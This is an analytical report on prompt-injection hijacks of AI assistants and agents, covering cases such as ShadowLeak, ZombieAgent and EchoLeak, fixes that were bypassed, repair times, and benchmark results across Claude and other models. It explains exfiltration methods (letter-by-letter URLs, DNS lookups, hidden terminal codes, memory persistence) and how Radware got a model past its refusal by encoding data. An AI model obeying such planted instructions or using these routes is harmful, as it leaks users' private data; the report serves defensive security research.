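The number of protections that attacks bypassed did not rise steadily. It averaged 0.3 for the three cases from 2023, 2.0 for the three from 2024 and 2025, and 0.8 for the six from 2026. The rise is much clearer at Microsoft, where attacks on its assistants bypassed none in Bing Chat, one in 2024 and four in EchoLeak. The attack on the agent from its subsidiary GitHub bypassed three. No attack in the table on another vendor's product bypassed more than one, even in 2026. How long attackers have been testing a vendor's products seems to matter more than the date.

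Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, do find a general increase in the number of stages attacks use. They divide attacks into seven stages, from getting text into the model's context to achieving the attacker's aim, and apply this scheme to 36 prominent studies and incidents. Early attacks used three stages and recent ones up to five. They report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in the abstract but at least 15 in the introduction, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

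Even if the increase is real, it doesn't show that defences improved. Two of the seven stages are persistence, where planted text stays in an agent's memory, and lateral movement, where an attack spreads to other systems. Attackers add these stages because agents now have memories and connections to exploit. The extra stages make an attack more harmful but no harder to carry out. Protections that attackers have to get round are better evidence of progress.

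The time researchers needed also suggests that hijacks moved to newer products. Aim Security's team spent about three months on EchoLeak, a bug in an assistant that other researchers had already attacked. Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in coding editors in six months. Nobody recorded the hours worked, and the editors' shared base layer helped Marzouk, but the difference is large enough that it probably reflects the products as well as the researchers.

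The table shows no trend in what users have to do. In seven of the twelve cases, the user only has to use the assistant normally on malicious content: two of the three from 2023, one of the three from 2024 and 2025, and four of the six from 2026. Some of the recent attacks need unusual conditions. The fake click needs a rogue extension, and it works silently only if a setting that is off by default has been turned on. The attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows needs broad access to private code. But the Kiro and Grok attacks start with a very common request, to summarise a web page.

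### The model or the software around it

Ten of these twelve attacks would fail against a model that ignored all instructions in the material it read. The other two, ClaudeBleed and the fake click, would still work because the command reaches Claude through the channel that Anthropic built for the user's own commands.

The fake click is the purest example, because Anthropic wrote the prompt that Claude receives and the attacker contributes no text. Manifold got the same result with three Claude models, as one would expect. Manifold files the attack under indirect prompt injection in OWASP's list of risks, but the label doesn't fit well, because training a model to resist planted instructions would not stop it. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, makes a similar simplification by attributing this and three other attacks from July to the same flaw. Each agent had been given powers an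 attacker would want, but the attacks need different repairs. A programmer can add the missing click check in an afternoon, while nobody knows how to make a model ignore every planted instruction.

Manifold's second finding was also an ordinary software flaw. Claude's side panel reads its permission mode from its own web address, so an altered address would make it start without any approval step. Anthropic closed the report because only the extension itself can currently set that address. The flaw would matter if someone found another bug that let outsiders change the address.

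Most of the other ten cases need both kinds of weakness. Bing Chat followed the planted text, and the chat window then loaded an image with no limit on where it came from. Kiro also followed planted text, but the damage came from letting an agent edit the file that controls which programs start. As far as outsiders can tell, nearly all the fixes in the table changed the surrounding software, not the model.

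*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used with language models. Five researchers reviewed each one by hand and judged only 116 to be related to language models. An attack had to pass through the model in 41 of those, but not in the other 75. The paper also cites an earlier collection in which the model was a necessary step in only 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities. These results are compatible with *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), which reports that the types of weakness in 295 GitHub advisories largely match those of conventional software.

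Even the 41 cases usually involve a mistake in ordinary code. In 20 of them, a program ran code or evaluated an expression that the model had written, and in seven it ran a database query from the model. Of these flaws, 51% were rated critical, and they seem unusually hard to repair. When Ma and colleagues asked AI coding agents to fix them, the agents often left the flaw in place or broke the feature. Of the failed patches analysed, 72% passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both.

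The evidence does not establish whether ordinary flaws make up a growing share of hijacks. Both exceptions in the table date from 2026, as does Koi's attack, but all three affect one browser extension. Ma and colleagues do not report how the split changed over time. Ordinary flaws already dominate the records they studied, which cover 2023 to 2025, so the mix may not have changed. The share in new disclosures is probably rising, if only because of the surge in AI tools that search code.

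In July 2026 researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and Largosoft described agent data injection, in which the attacker forges a fact that the agent relies on, such as a sender's name or a button's identity. For example, a comment that falsely appears to come from a project's maintainer could lead a coding agent to run a stranger's command while doing the user's task. A model trained to ignore planted instructions might still be fooled, because the attacker forges a fact instead of planting an instruction.

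### Old surfaces and researchers' attention

Researchers are still publishing write-ups of hijacks in older kinds of agent, which suggests that these agents have not become safe. Between 7 July and 20 August 2026, The Hacker News reported hijacks of eight named products, covering all five surfaces: chat assistants (Grok and the consumer Copilot), office documents (Rovo and Copilot for Word), tool connectors (Azure DevOps), coding tools (Kiro and GitHub's Agentic Workflows) and browser agents (Claude for Chrome).

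New attack surfaces also keep appearing. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* that an attacker could use a single phishing link to hijack OpenAI's tool for building workplace agents and create malicious ones.

However, a gap in the record may only mean that researchers moved on to other products. Rehberger mainly attacked chatbots in 2023, Microsoft's and GitHub's assistants in 2024, and coding agents in August 2025. Only one of the 29 posts in the August 2025 series was about ordinary ChatGPT, because Rehberger was working on other products, but it showed a serious leak that let an attacker steal a user's chat history and stored memories.

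Defences on the older surfaces have improved somewhat, but seemingly mostly at companies whose flaws researchers have already exposed. The original image attack on Bing Chat stopped working in 2023, and later attacks on Microsoft's assistants had to use other routes to get data out. A new vendor can still release a similar product without those protections, which may be why the attacks on Rovo and Grok in 2026 were so short.

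### Who writes, and about what

Security companies produced seven of the eight findings from the summer of 2026, and Håkon Måløy reported the eighth, in Copilot for Word. Many of these companies sell protection for agents. Invariant Labs recommended its own product in the post that announced tool poisoning. When CyberScoop covered ClaudeBleed in May, Ax Sharma commented that monitoring an agent's prompts was "fundamentally insufficient". Sharma is head of research at Manifold, which sells a different kind of monitoring. Later that month, Manifold reported flaws it had found in the extension that ClaudeBleed affected.

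Manifold had a commercial motive, but The Hacker News checked its claims against the extension's code and confirmed them. Commercial motives do affect which bugs the public hears about. A company that sells browser security will look for bugs in browser agents, and will prefer a product with millions of users to an obscure one that may be less secure. Independent researchers have preferences too, but Rehberger's series at least covered lesser-known tools such as Amp, OpenHands and Cline.

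Write-ups also rarely mention the products that withstood an attack. Rehberger's list does not show how many tools he tested without finding a reportable bug. Marzouk's work is more informative because several attacks succeeded against every editor tested. Adversa's 40% success rate on Grok is also useful because it shows how often attempts failed. If more researchers published their failed attempts and the hours they spent, outsiders could estimate whether bugs were becoming harder to find.

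The preference for elaborate attacks probably distorts the record most, because a researcher who finds the 2023 image flaw in another chatbot has little to write about. The short attacks of 2026 are therefore more telling, since researchers had good reason to publish something cleverer but were still reporting assistants that leaked data after a user asked for a summary of a web page.

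## Fixes that were bypassed and bugs that returned

When researchers hijack the same product twice, the two attacks are easier to compare than hijacks of Grok and Kiro, which different companies make for different purposes. The vendor and attack surface stay roughly the same, so the second attack shows what the first fix did. If the fix removed the cause, the two attacks should have little in common, but if it closed only one route, the researchers should be able to reuse most of the old attack and replace a single part. They also know the product better by then, so a quick second success partly reflects practice.

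### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading web pages, and the user's email if connected, before writing a report. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how one email could make it leak personal data from a mailbox. The email contained instructions in text too small or pale for a person to notice. When the user asked for a report on the day's messages, the agent found an employee's name and address in another email and opened a web address containing those details. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could neither see nor block it.

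The model at first refused a plain request to send the data, and refused again when Radware presented the request as the user's own. Radware made progress by telling the model which browsing tool to use and to retry after each failure. The attack succeeded every time in repeated tests once the email also asked the model to encode the data, supposedly as a security measure. Radware believes that the software handling the request then received only a string that looked harmless.

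Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues*, after the fix ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as it received them, so it could no longer add a name to the end of one.

On 26 September, about seven weeks after the fix, Radware reported a way round it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack email that supplies a ready-made web address for every letter and digit. The model spells out the secret by opening these addresses one at a time. To keep the characters in order, Radware prepared a separate set of 36 addresses for each position, so a secret of 20 letters and digits needs 720 addresses. The attack leaks the data without breaking OpenAI's rule. Radware had changed little else. The attack still began with an email and used the same decoy HR website.

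OpenAI had also tried to stop hijacks from lasting beyond one chat by preventing ChatGPT from using its long-term memory after it had used a connector, such as Gmail, in the same chat. Radware bypassed this restriction by reversing the order. A shared file made ChatGPT store a rule to read a certain email before answering any message, and in later chats ChatGPT used its memory first and Gmail second. Chang and colleagues explain that memory is hard to defend because a stored rule can return to the context as trusted guidance even if it came from a stranger's file.

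OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December. The following month, it described how it checks web addresses against an index of public ones. Rehberger considers this a significant improvement, but he points out in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that the letter-by-letter trick still works if the attacker's pages are in the index. A large website probably already has 36 suitable pages. Rehberger had described the trick in 2023, two years before OpenAI introduced the check.

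Rehberger suggests that agents should not open the same address twice in a session. ZombieAgent's numbered addresses would also bypass this rule, since the model opens each one only once, but the attacker would need hundreds of indexed pages instead of 36.

Anthropic had the same problem. In July 2026 Willison described an attack on Claude that extracted a user's name, home city and employer letter by letter. Anthropic had reportedly already found the flaw itself, and it stopped Claude's page-reading tool from following links in the pages it fetched. Users lose a useful feature, but attackers can no longer make a malicious use of it look safe.

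### The image leak

ChatGPT's older image leak took even longer to close. Rehberger found ways past the address check that OpenAI had introduced in December 2023, and presented some of them at a security conference in 2024. Around August 2025, OpenAI tightened the check, which stopped the attacks Rehberger had demonstrated. That autumn, Radware still leaked data through images, but found this method less reliable and easier to block than having ChatGPT open addresses itself.

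ShadowLeak was possible partly because OpenAI had a check on images but, as far as Radware could see, no comparable restriction on the addresses Deep Research could open. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the company has since extended the check to Deep Research and its Atlas browser. Rehberger expects more gaps like this because not every developer at a large company will know that a protection exists.

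Rehberger counts dozens of leaks of this kind across the industry since 2023. Most occurred in new products with an old flaw, so they don't show that earlier vendors' fixes failed. Some vendors release products before fixing the flaw. In November 2025, Willison noted that Google listed data theft through the browser agent in Antigravity, its coding tool, as a known issue that it was working to fix. Because Google had already listed the issue, researchers could not claim a bounty for reporting it.

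### Terminal output and network lookups

A terminal, the text window in which developers run commands, treats certain character sequences as instructions to change colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. In 2023 David Leadbeater showed that one such sequence made the Mac's Terminal program look up a domain name. The lookup reaches a server that the domain's owner chooses, so anyone who can write a secret into the name can send it to that server.

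In late 2024, Rehberger's Embrace The Red post *Terminal DiLLMa* showed that instructions in a file or web page could make a language model print these sequences when the user asked for a summary. In the demonstrations, a test program flashed text, wrote to the user's clipboard and leaked data through Terminal without a click. Rehberger recommended that programs print such characters in a harmless, visible form by default.

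The sequences can also hide an attacker's instructions from the user. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) gives an example of a tool whose output includes a sentence in white text on a white background. The model reads that Python downloads must come from a particular server, but the developer can't see the sentence.

Rehberger returned to the Terminal leak in July 2026 with a spreadsheet that had instructions in one cell. A question about one customer made the model collect data from other rows and print it in a sequence that triggered a lookup, according to Chang and colleagues. By mid-July Apple had changed Terminal to stop this, without publishing a CVE identifier, according to Security Arsenal's *macOS Terminal ANSI Escape Code DNS Exfiltration* (2026). The change applies to the sequences that cause lookups, so the white-text trick presumably still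 works.

The leak persisted for about three years after Leadbeater's talk because Apple treated the sequences as Terminal features and each developer of an AI tool had to defend against them separately, not because anyone bypassed a fix. Apple's single change should now protect every tool that prints to its Terminal.

DNS lookups have repeatedly caused security problems in other agents, even though attackers have used them to smuggle out data for over a decade. Claude Code could run several lookup commands without asking the user, and planted instructions could make it use them to send out a developer's keys. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* dates Anthropic's fix to early June 2025. According to a summary on daily.dev, Anthropic removed the commands from the list of those that could run without approval.

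A similar leak then appeared in the sandbox where Claude runs code. The sandbox blocked web traffic, but DNS lookups happened before the filter could act. Anthropic fixed the flaw but later reintroduced it, according to Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox*. In March 2026, the security company Check Point also disclosed a leak through DNS lookups in ChatGPT, described in *ChatGPT's Hidden Exfiltration Channel*.

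### Microsoft's Copilots

Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data through a link in Rehberger's 2024 attack and through a relayed image request in EchoLeak. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another set of flaws that Rehberger later found. Copilot could preview web-page code, and the preview could leak data by loading a font. Microsoft patched this in early 2026, according to daily.dev. Varonis later reported SearchLeak, a chain of three weaknesses that could steal emails and files after one click on a link. Microsoft has fixed that too, the Cloud Security Alliance reports.

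Each fix had some effect, since nobody simply repeated the previous attack. But Copilot still followed the attacker's instructions in every case, so researchers only needed to find another way to get data out.

Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document can make Copilot for Word change the figures in a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file, which can then affect the next report. Måløy reported the flaw in March 2026. Microsoft first blocked the wording of Måløy's instructions and later moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. According to The Hacker News, Måløy got the full attack working again the next day on GPT-5.6 with modified instructions, and it still worked on 28 July. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker to make it resist planted instructions. Closing an outbound channel would not have helped either, because the attack alters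 the document the user asked for and doesn't need to send data out.

### Which fixes held

The fixes in these sequences, together with two from Bing Chat and Claude for Chrome, fall into five types.

| Type of fix | What the vendor changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering known text | Copilot for Word blocked the reported wording | Bypassed with new wording |
| Retraining or replacing the model | Copilot for Word moved to GPT-5.5 | Bypassed the next day on GPT-5.6 |
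| Closing an outbound channel | Bing Chat limited where images could come from (2023) | No known bypass |
| Closing an outbound channel | ChatGPT checked image addresses (2023) | Bypassed by 2024, tightened in 2025 |
| Closing an outbound channel | Microsoft 365 Copilot stopped displaying links (2024) | Bypassed by EchoLeak about six months later |
| Closing an outbound channel | ChatGPT stopped altering web addresses (2025) | Bypassed in about seven weeks |
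| Closing an outbound channel | Apple's Terminal stopped making lookups (2026) | No known bypass |
| Requiring approval | Claude Code asked before running lookup commands (2025) | No known bypass |
| Removing a permission | ChatGPT blocked memory after a connector (2025) | Bypassed by reversing the order |
| Removing a permission | Claude for Chrome limited outside callers to nine tasks (2026) | Stopped other commands, but a fake click still started the nine |
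| Removing a permission | Claude stopped following links in fetched pages (2026) | No known bypass |

Researchers fully bypassed six of the eleven fixes and partly bypassed one. Eleven is far too few to rank the types of fix, especially with only one example each of filtering, retraining and approval. Two of the four fixes they did not bypass date from July 2026 or shortly before, so researchers have had little time to attack them.

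Most of the bypassed fixes tried to distinguish harmful versions of an action from harmless ones, and researchers found harmful versions that looked harmless, such as an unaltered address or a link in unusual notation. Anthropic's ban on following links and Apple's change to Terminal instead removed the action. A vendor can remove an action only when users will not miss it much, which is rarely true of reading email or opening web pages.

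The table can also understate the benefit of retraining. A new model might cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 5%, yet a researcher who keeps rewording the attack could still report a bypass. Måløy's account, as reported, gives no success rate before or after the change of model, so it doesn't show whether the attack became harder.

### Time from report to fix

Public dates allow at least a rough estimate of the repair time for ten of the bugs, and a minimum for two more.

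| Bug | Reported | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat image leak | April 2023 | One to two months |
| ChatGPT image leak | Early 2023 | At least eight months, for a partial fix |
| Google Bard image leak | September 2023 | Less than a month |
| GitHub Copilot Chat image leak | February 2024 | About four months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot link leak | February 2024 | Up to five months |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | About five months |
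| ShadowLeak | June 2025 | About seven weeks |
| ZombieAgent | September 2025 | 81 days |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | About eight months |
| Copilot for Word | March 2026 | Still open after 144 days |
| ClaudeBleed | April 2026 | 9 days, for a partial fix |
| Claude for Chrome, fake click | May 2026 | Still open after 54 days |

For the ten bugs with at least a partial fix, the fix took between three and four months on average, compared with HackerOne's latest average of 62 days for flaws of all kinds. Researchers may be more inclined to publish a timeline when a vendor has kept them waiting, which would exaggerate the gap. But leaving out the two unrepaired bugs makes the average too low. Fix times show no clear trend over the years, and severe bugs were not always fixed quickly. CoSnitch, which the United Nations University lists at a severity of 8.8 out of 10, was among the slowest.

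Most of these products run on the vendor's own servers, so waiting for customers to install a patch cannot explain the delay. Closing an attack route without breaking a feature takes work, and some vendors needed more than one attempt, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

### Fixes that nobody writes about

Researchers who fail to bypass a fix usually have nothing to publish, so published cases can overstate how often fixes fail. Suppose vendors make 40 fixes, of which 30 hold and 10 are bypassed. If researchers publish all 10 bypasses but report only 3 of the fixes that held, 10 of the 13 published cases, or 77%, are failures, while the true failure rate is 25%.

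The count of seven bypasses in eleven fixes has this bias, because several of the sequences are well known because a fix failed. The twelve hijacks compared earlier are a somewhat better sample, since they were chosen without regard to what happened to their fixes. Seven of them led to a known fix. Researchers later bypassed three of those fixes, at least in part: ChatGPT's image check, Microsoft 365 Copilot's removal of links and the limit on Claude for Chrome. The fixes for Bing Chat, Bard, EchoLeak and Kiro have no known bypass. Three in seven is lower than seven in eleven, which fits the objection, but it is still a lot for security repairs. The true rate could be higher, because researchers may not have seriously tested the other four.

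Some fixes held when researchers checked them. Rehberger found that Microsoft's 2024 fix had stopped the link attack and that OpenAI's August 2025 changes had stopped the earlier attacks on ChatGPT. But both checks concerned the original attack, which is the easiest test for a fix to pass. Radware's weaker results with images come closer to a real test, because its researchers were looking for any route that worked and found images less useful.

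None of these accounts describes a researcher who spent weeks trying to defeat a fix and gave up. People more often publish reports like Tenable's *HackedGPT*, which describes several new leaks in ChatGPT, including a bypass of its safety features. Vendors presumably have records of their own testers' failed attempts, but the public mostly learns of internal work when an outsider reports a bug the vendor already knew about, as happened with the letter-by-letter attack on Claude.

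## Controlled tests of resistance across model generations

In a controlled test, testers attack an agent a set number of times and count both the failures and the successes. They can then work out how many hijacks a known amount of effort produces. Disclosures of individual bugs can't show this, because researchers mostly leave out their failed attempts. Testers can also run the same attacks against several generations of a model to see whether it has become harder to fool.

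Controlled tests cover less than disclosures do. Most place a model in a simulated office or software project and check whether it obeys a planted instruction, which is only one of the four links in a hijack. Such tests would not detect a flaw in the surrounding software, such as the missing click check in Claude for Chrome.

Many of the public figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents of test results that accompany new Claude models. Of the Claude model lines discussed here, Sonnet is the cheapest, Opus is usually more capable, and Mythos is usually the most capable. Fable is the same model as Mythos with extra safeguards against misuse.

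### Attempts, scenarios and persistence

Suppose a tester attacks an agent in 10 scenarios, 20 times in each, and 6 of the 200 attempts succeed, all in two scenarios. The success rate is 3% per attempt but 20% per scenario, because at least one attempt worked in two of the ten. Testers also report success within k attempts, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a scenario succeeds. In this example, it rises from 3% for one attempt to 20% for twenty.

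The success rate per attempt matters most to an attacker who sends one email to thousands of strangers. An attacker who wants a particular company's files can keep trying, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts is a better measure of that risk.

A model's measured resistance can depend heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. VentureBeat reported results for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

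### The Gray Swan benchmark

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI models. It built the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants attacked leading models in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. They tried to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

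The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. Testers can replay these against any new model. Because they were chosen for their success, the attacks are stronger than a typical planted instruction, but their writers designed them for older models and could not adjust them to a new one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the chance that an attack succeeds on a single attempt and the chance that it succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. The last column shows what the 15-attempt figure would be if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

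| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15, measured | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Opus 5 was clearly harder to hijack than its predecessor and did much better than other companies' models. The best of those, Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. If anything, the comparison was unfair to Claude, because Gray Swan attacked Claude models without additional safeguards, while the other models ran as their vendors offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards.

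The last column gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)^15, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and (1 − p)^15 is the chance that all 15 fail. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result is almost twice the measured rate.

The formula overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts because successes cluster in certain scenarios. If an attack works 31% of the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, its average success rate is 3.1% per attempt. After 15 attempts in each scenario, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in that one scenario and in none of the others, so the rate would be about 10%, not the 37.6% the formula gives. Attempts can also resemble one another, so that when one fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

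Clustering matters more as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Persistence therefore helps an attacker less than the formula suggests, at least if the attacker has a fixed stock of attacks. Someone who studied the resistant scenarios might devise new attacks for them.

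Gray Swan has since enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, the attack success rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 4.8%, more than double the July figure. The rate for the same model rose because the test had changed. Gray Swan had added attacks from a newer contest, and some requests now went to an older Claude model. A drop in success rates from one card to the next is therefore good evidence of progress only if both cards used the same version of the test.

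On the enlarged benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% against Fable 5. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Five of the 7,124 individual attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. A rate based on so few successes is imprecise, but about 28 attacks would have succeeded at Opus 5's rate of 0.4%, so the improvement is probably real.

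The enlarged benchmark also left out models that participants had targeted in the recent contests, because people tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting. Models do worse when attackers can practise on them, so leaving these out makes the comparison fairer.

### A warning about fixed lists of attacks

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. The team attacked each defence with methods that adapted to it, including automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and human testers. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of these attacks.

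The title refers to the order in which the developer and the attacker act. A developer builds a defence, often consulting a list of known attacks, and then tests it on a similar list. A real attacker sees the finished defence and can look for attacks it misses. A low attack success rate on a fixed list may therefore show only that the defence stops the attacks on that list.

The Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed list of attacks, though its organisers refresh it with attacks from new contests. Anthropic had already retired the benchmark's predecessor, Agent Red Teaming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, explains that Claude models had scored close to perfect on the older benchmark for several releases, so it could hardly distinguish one Claude model from the next. Anthropic's system cards cite Nasr and colleagues and add tests in which the attacker learns.

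### Automated attacks on coding agents

Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, improves through search, reinforcement learning and suggestions from people. In the coding test, it makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The July card showed a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. When the models used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and had no added safeguards, Shade's success rate fell from 7.03% of attempts to 0.56%.

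The number of scenarios that Shade breached at least once fell less, from 23 of 40 on Opus 4.8 to 13 on Opus 5. Its roughly 45 successes against Opus 5 clustered in those 13 scenarios. If they had been spread at random across all 40, Shade would have breached about 27.

Shade's ability to adapt was also limited in this test. Gray Swan trained it on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones, so its training included no responses from Opus 5. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore have come from differences between Opus 5 and the earlier models, rather than from Opus 5 being much harder to fool.

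The September card showed more clearly how much that mattered. Gray Swan had built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the results with thinking, first for the earlier attacker and then for the stronger one. The last column adds Anthropic's probes, programs that inspect what a tool returns and flag anything resembling a planted instruction.

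| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% of attempts, 7 of 40 scenarios | 19.5%, 36 of 40 | 15.8%, 35 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7%, 27 of 40 | 90.9%, 40 of 40 | 18.2%, 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7%, 31 of 40 | 86.9%, 40 of 40 | 34.1%, 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3%, 31 of 40 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |

In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.56% of the time. Two months later, a better attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts. Nasr and colleagues had described almost exactly this kind of reversal.

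The heavier search found weaknesses in nearly all of the 40 scenarios, which strongly suggests that they had been common but hard to find. The scenarios were the same as before, so the difference came from the attacker.

Anthropic considers the stronger test useful but unrealistically favourable to the attacker, who trains on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may get them detected. These are reasonable grounds for not treating 90.9% as the risk to an ordinary user. However, an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on a private account, where nobody will notice the failed attempts.

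Anthropic does not name the models the stronger attacker trained on. If they included Opus 5, the attacker's high success rate against that model would be less surprising, but the model would be just as vulnerable.

The probes reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2%, but Shade still breached every scenario at least once. The probes would stop most single attacks but not a persistent attacker.

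### The older model behind the new one

The September results are harder to interpret because an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answered some requests sent to newer models. This happens when Anthropic's classifiers, which look for requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons rather than for hijacking, block a request. The same happens to requests from Fable 5.1 customers. Earlier cards reported tests of the new models without this safeguard, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave the blocking classifiers on.

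Coding tasks often trigger the cyber classifier. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the 9.3% rate mostly reflects Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, which probably explains why the rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.7% in September against the same attacker.

With the stronger attacker, every attack that succeeded in the Fable 5.1 test was in a request that the older model answered. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of the attacks in them worked. But the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so these figures don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the diverted requests.

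The older model, Opus 4.8, contributed less to the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 again answered 57% of the requests and obeyed the attacker every time, at least 79% of the attacks that Opus 5 handled itself must still have succeeded.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that prompt injection is nearly solved and that the fallback is the main remaining problem. It recommends letting users disable the fallback, so that a blocked request fails, or at least using Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Disabling the fallback would remove the weakness. Switching to Opus 5 would have helped against the earlier attacker but much less against the stronger one.

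Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison between the two attackers, because none of its requests went to an older model in the earlier test. The number of scenarios breached still rose from 7 to 36, so although the fallback was a serious weakness, it cannot explain the stronger attacker's success in general.

### Agents that use a screen or a browser

Anthropic has also published results for agents that operate a whole computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In these tests, Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. For browser agents, professional testers prepared the attacks, and Anthropic runs each scenario ten times. Anthropic checks that the agent encounters the planted text, so an attack cannot fail just because the agent never read it.

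The table gives results with thinking from the June and July cards. All but the last column are without added safeguards.

| Model | Computer use | Browser | Browser scenarios breached with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% of attempts, 6 of 14 scenarios | 50.7% of attempts, 98 of 129 scenarios | 7 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
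| Sonnet 5 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The gains in computer use may have begun earlier. VentureBeat reported a figure of 78.6% for Opus 4.6, which matches 11 of 14 scenarios, so Anthropic probably used a test of the same size in February. If so, the number of scenarios breached in the Opus line fell from 11 to 7 to 1 in less than six months, although the attacker and the scenarios may have changed.

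With only 14 scenarios, small differences mean little. In September Anthropic reported two successes in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, and treated the difference as noise. More importantly, it corrected earlier cards in which Gray Swan had labelled some results for Claude 5 models "without thinking" even though the models had been thinking. The attack success rate for Opus 5 in computer use without thinking had appeared as 0.39%, but was 3.57% in the corrected test, so a developer who turned thinking off to save money would have greatly underestimated the risk.

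The browser results without safeguards improved greatly between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The zeros in the last column come from what Anthropic calls auto mode, which combines the probes on incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zero for Opus 5. Anthropic had called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it introduced Opus 4.5 less than a year earlier.

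Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it does not prove the true rate is zero. When something never happens in n independent trials, statisticians usually allow for a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ n, which is 2.3% for 129 scenarios. This limit applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

More importantly, the attacks were not new. Anthropic called the browser test adaptive in its June and July cards, but explained in the September card that the attacks came from testing Opus 4.7 and were then applied to later models. The list of attacks was therefore fixed for every model in the table. The test shows real progress, because Anthropic's newer models and safeguards stop attacks that used to work, but it doesn't measure what professional testers could do with a few weeks to study auto mode.

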